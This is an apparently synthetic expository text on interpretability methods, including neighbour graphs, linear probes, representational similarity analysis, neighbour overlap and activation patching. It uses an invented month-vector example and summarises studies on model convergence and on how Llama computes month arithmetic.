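*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extended control tasks to cues besides the word itself. It trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate and removes everything else a probe could learn.

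*Excess Separability* looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training by comparing two sets of test items. It requires a further control, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. A probe for the order of the months needs a similar control, because the last four months all end in "ber" and the probe could get part of the order right from spelling alone.

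### A probe that succeeds where the graph shows nothing

A property can be easy to read from the vectors and still have almost no effect on which points are neighbours. In this invented example, each month has a vector of two numbers. The first is the month's position in an arbitrary list:

May, October, January, December, August, March, April, November, June, February, September, July.

The second is the month's calendar number divided by 100. May is therefore (1, 0.05), October is (2, 0.10), and July is (12, 0.07).

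Months next to each other in the list are about 1.00 apart, and all other pairs are at least 2 apart. Linking months that are less than 1.5 apart therefore produces a chain in the order of the list. Only two of the eleven links, January–December and March–April, join months that are adjacent in the calendar. A random order would also give two such links on average. The path from January to February has seven links and runs through August.

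A probe with weights 0 and 100 predicts every month's number without error. This is not overfitting, because if the months were numbered in random order, a probe with two weights and a constant would explain an average of only 18% of the variance.

The graph doesn't reflect calendar order because the second number adds at most 0.6% to the length of any link. Rescaling both numbers to the same spread would make the graph depend on calendar order again, but this would do little in a real model. If calendar order took up one of 1,000 equally variable directions, it would contribute only 0.1% of the average squared distance between two vectors.

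*Fresh in memory* (2025) may describe a real case in which a probe finds a distinction that a neighbour graph would miss. The study trained a model on several datasets in succession, then used probes to tell from the model's activations at which stage it had learned about something. A probe could tell the earliest stage from the latest with over 90% accuracy. The study did not build a neighbour graph, but one would probably mix the stages, because their activations overlapped substantially when plotted.

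A graph can also reveal what a probe misses. In the invented example, someone who probes only for calendar order will never discover that an unrelated property determines nearly all the distances, whereas the graph shows this immediately. In *Concept Formation and Alignment in Language Models*, Khatir and Reddy (2024) chose graphs over probes for a similar reason, arguing that probing results depend on the chosen tasks, data and measures. They built their graphs without labels but still needed labels to check what the communities meant.

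### Both methods on the same sentences

Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, applied both methods to the same set of short sentences. The sentences express states ranging from despair to a sense of unity with everything, in an order inspired by contemplative traditions, philosophy and psychology. Each has a score from −5 to 5 and belongs to one of seven tiers, called Collapse, Striving, Conflict, Activation, Growth, Clarity and Unity. Zhao used four models to turn the sentences into vectors.

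A linear probe predicted the scores with an R² of 0.78 for the model BGE. Zhao then removed the probe's direction from every vector,

x′ = x − (x · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. This lowered R² to 0.64 for BGE, and by 0.11 to 0.14 for the other three models. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores changed almost nothing. After the removal, the original probe would predict the same score for every sentence, so the 0.64 must come from a newly fitted probe. About four fifths of what the first probe could explain was therefore still readable from other directions.

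The graphs added information about the tiers. At k = 30, 44% of the links in BGE's graph joined sentences from the same tier and 26% joined sentences from adjacent tiers. If the tiers were equally large, random links would give 14% and 24%. Among links that left a tier, 47% led to an adjacent one, compared with 29% by chance, so the graph reflected the order of the tiers as well as the tiers themselves. The tiers also differed in how often the shortest path between two of their sentences stayed inside the tier, which happened for 85% of paths in Collapse and 84% in Unity, but only 35% in Growth.

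Zhao also concludes that the middle tiers form a corridor between the low and high ones, but the evidence is weaker. Walks that started in a low tier and repeatedly moved to the most similar unvisited neighbour passed through Activation 98.5% of the time before reaching Unity. But these walks averaged 48.5 steps. Even if each step led to one of seven equally large tiers at random, a walk of that length would miss a given tier less than once in 1,000 attempts.

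These results concern how the models represent texts, not the states the texts describe. Zhao treats the tiers as a working hypothesis and does not claim that the models have subjective experience. The results don't show that human consciousness follows this scale, or that the models use the direction, because the effect of removing it was tested only on a probe's predictions.

### Comparing all the distances at once

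Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of pairwise distances. For the months, one table holds the distances between the twelve vectors, and the other holds the number of months between each pair, counted the shorter way round the calendar. The result is the correlation between the two tables across all 66 pairs. Shuffling the names of the months shows the correlation expected by chance, as in Cowley and colleagues' comparison of water words with temperatures.

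Months evenly spaced on a circle would have a rank correlation of 1, because the straight-line distance between two months always grows with their distance in the calendar. In the invented example with the arbitrary list, the ordinary correlation is −0.07, so RSA fails to detect the calendar order, as the graph does. Like a graph checked against the calendar, RSA can support the claims of structure and match, but not the claim of use. RSA needs an expected distance for every pair, while a graph can be checked against the order alone.

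Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, developed versions of RSA that pay less attention to exact distances. They replace each distance d with

- 0 if d is at most l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u,
- 1 if d is at least u.

They reason that differences between very small distances may be noise, and that differences between very large ones may vary between individuals without affecting function. Another version links all pairs less than u apart and fills the table with shortest-path lengths. For months on a circle, these path lengths would match the calendar, just as they matched the years for the decades on an arc.

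Lin and Kriegeskorte tested the thresholded tables on brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 images. They tried to identify each of eight brain regions in one person by finding the table most similar to its own among those of the other people. Compressing the smallest and largest distances neither harmed identification nor significantly improved it over plain distances. Tables that distinguished only very close neighbours did significantly worse.

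Lin and Kriegeskorte also tried to identify the layers of an image-recognition network across ten copies trained from different random starting points. With strong noise, tables that kept most of the distance information worked better than tables that were close to a simple list of links. The researchers conclude that their results do not support replacing distances with graph-like descriptions in general.

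Path lengths are useful when the connections between points matter. A curve shaped like a figure eight can have a tiny gap where it would otherwise cross itself. Closing the gap hardly changes the straight-line distances, but it creates shortcuts that change many of the path lengths. A single wrong link in a neighbour graph has the same effect.

### Shared neighbours and the claim that models converge

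Neighbour overlap, which Khatir and colleagues used for tokens, compares two models without using the calendar order of the months. The score is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. With twelve months and k = 2, the score expected by chance is 2/11, or 18%. A high score does not show that the structure matches the calendar, because two models that both arranged the months by word frequency would have a perfect score.

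In 2024, Huh and colleagues used this measure to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that models become more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They compared language models and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures, using k = 10.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two biases in comparisons of representations between models. Some similarity measures give unrelated vectors a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs (1,024 for two models with 32 layers each), which can raise the best score by chance.

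To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, recalculated the final score each time, and found a threshold τ that chance would exceed in only 5% of cases. The corrected score is

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)),

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible score. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

The correction weakened the evidence for convergence from linear CKA, a widely used measure that compares all the similarities within each set of vectors at once. The correlation between its scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that neighbour overlap does not test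 agreement on distances.

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested it in much larger collections. On average, a language model and an image model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in one of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same picture of a car because there are few other cars. In a large one, the image model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same type of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew.

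Language models do seem to have more in common with each other. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 of them and found that relations between concepts were similar even after a correction like that of Gröger and colleagues. They also measured how the vector for a concept shifts when the prompt emphasises, for example, its category or the feelings it evokes. Models whose shifts were more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B tended to score higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between this similarity and model size was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant.

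These findings matter for paths because models that roughly agree about neighbours can still give different paths. Two models may link the same months but give different path lengths if the links are weighted by distance. If the overlap is as low as 0.135, most of the links differ as well.

### Activation patching as a test of use

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information by copying an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher asks the model which month comes six months after October and saves an activation. The researcher then asks which month comes two months after April, replacing the model's own activation with the saved one. If the saved activation contains the starting month and the model uses it, the answer should change from June to December, two months after October.

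*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used a variant of this test on 144 questions about months. At the token for the starting month, it moved the activation to another month's position on the circle and set everything else to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore contains information that these models use. GPT-2 also has a circle of months but answered only 10 of the 144 questions correctly, so a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

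Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked how Llama-3.1-8B gets from the starting month to the answer. They found that in layer 18, at the last token of the question, the model combines the month and the number of months to add. Their probes could not reliably find a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25, which suggests that the model does not get the answer by moving around the circle.

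The model answers questions about months by doing ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such transplants worked about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly. Transplants in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with the sum from the months question, or with that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

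The two studies are compatible because later layers can read the month in the question from the circle without the model moving around the circle to find the answer. Llama therefore uses the order of the months but calculates with their numbers, and a ring-shaped neighbour graph does not show that calculation. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap for weekdays. Moving an activation along the ring towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted.

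In other tasks too, the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information that affects its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions in Qwen3 14B that often identify the broader category a concept belongs to, but changing these directions had little effect on the model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Some activations affected the count although probes could barely read it from them, while others contained a readable count but had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the SAE features most similar to a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that affect the model's behaviour.

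Removing a probe's direction during a run often leaves the information in place, so it is not a simple test of whether the model uses that information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a vector (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. A model that reads the first number will fail and one that reads the second will be unaffected, even though y is still present in both cases.

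This also happened in trained models. A small transformer that tracked the nesting depth of brackets lost nearly a third of its accuracy when one direction was removed, but a new probe recovered the depth as well as before. Jiang therefore kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when the same number of random directions was removed.

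Patching has similar weaknesses. The answer can stay the same because the model has a second copy of the information, and Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that patching can also change the answer through a normally inactive pathway. A convincing study therefore predicts the specific new answer, as Feucht and colleagues did, rather than just reporting that the output changed.

| Method | Labels needed | Main false positive | Main false negative |
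|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph | None to build it, but a known order to check it | Links due to hubs, spelling or another shared property | The property has little effect on distances |
| Linear probe | A value for each example | The probe memorises words or relies on surface cues | The information is present in a nonlinear form |
| RSA | An expected distance for each pair | Another property produces similar distances | Other properties dominate the distances |
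| Neighbour overlap | None, but the same items in both models | The models share only coarse categories or effects of word frequency | The models encode the same property but differ in others that determine the neighbours |
| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts with predicted answers | The replacement works through a normally inactive pathway | Another copy of the information preserves the answer |
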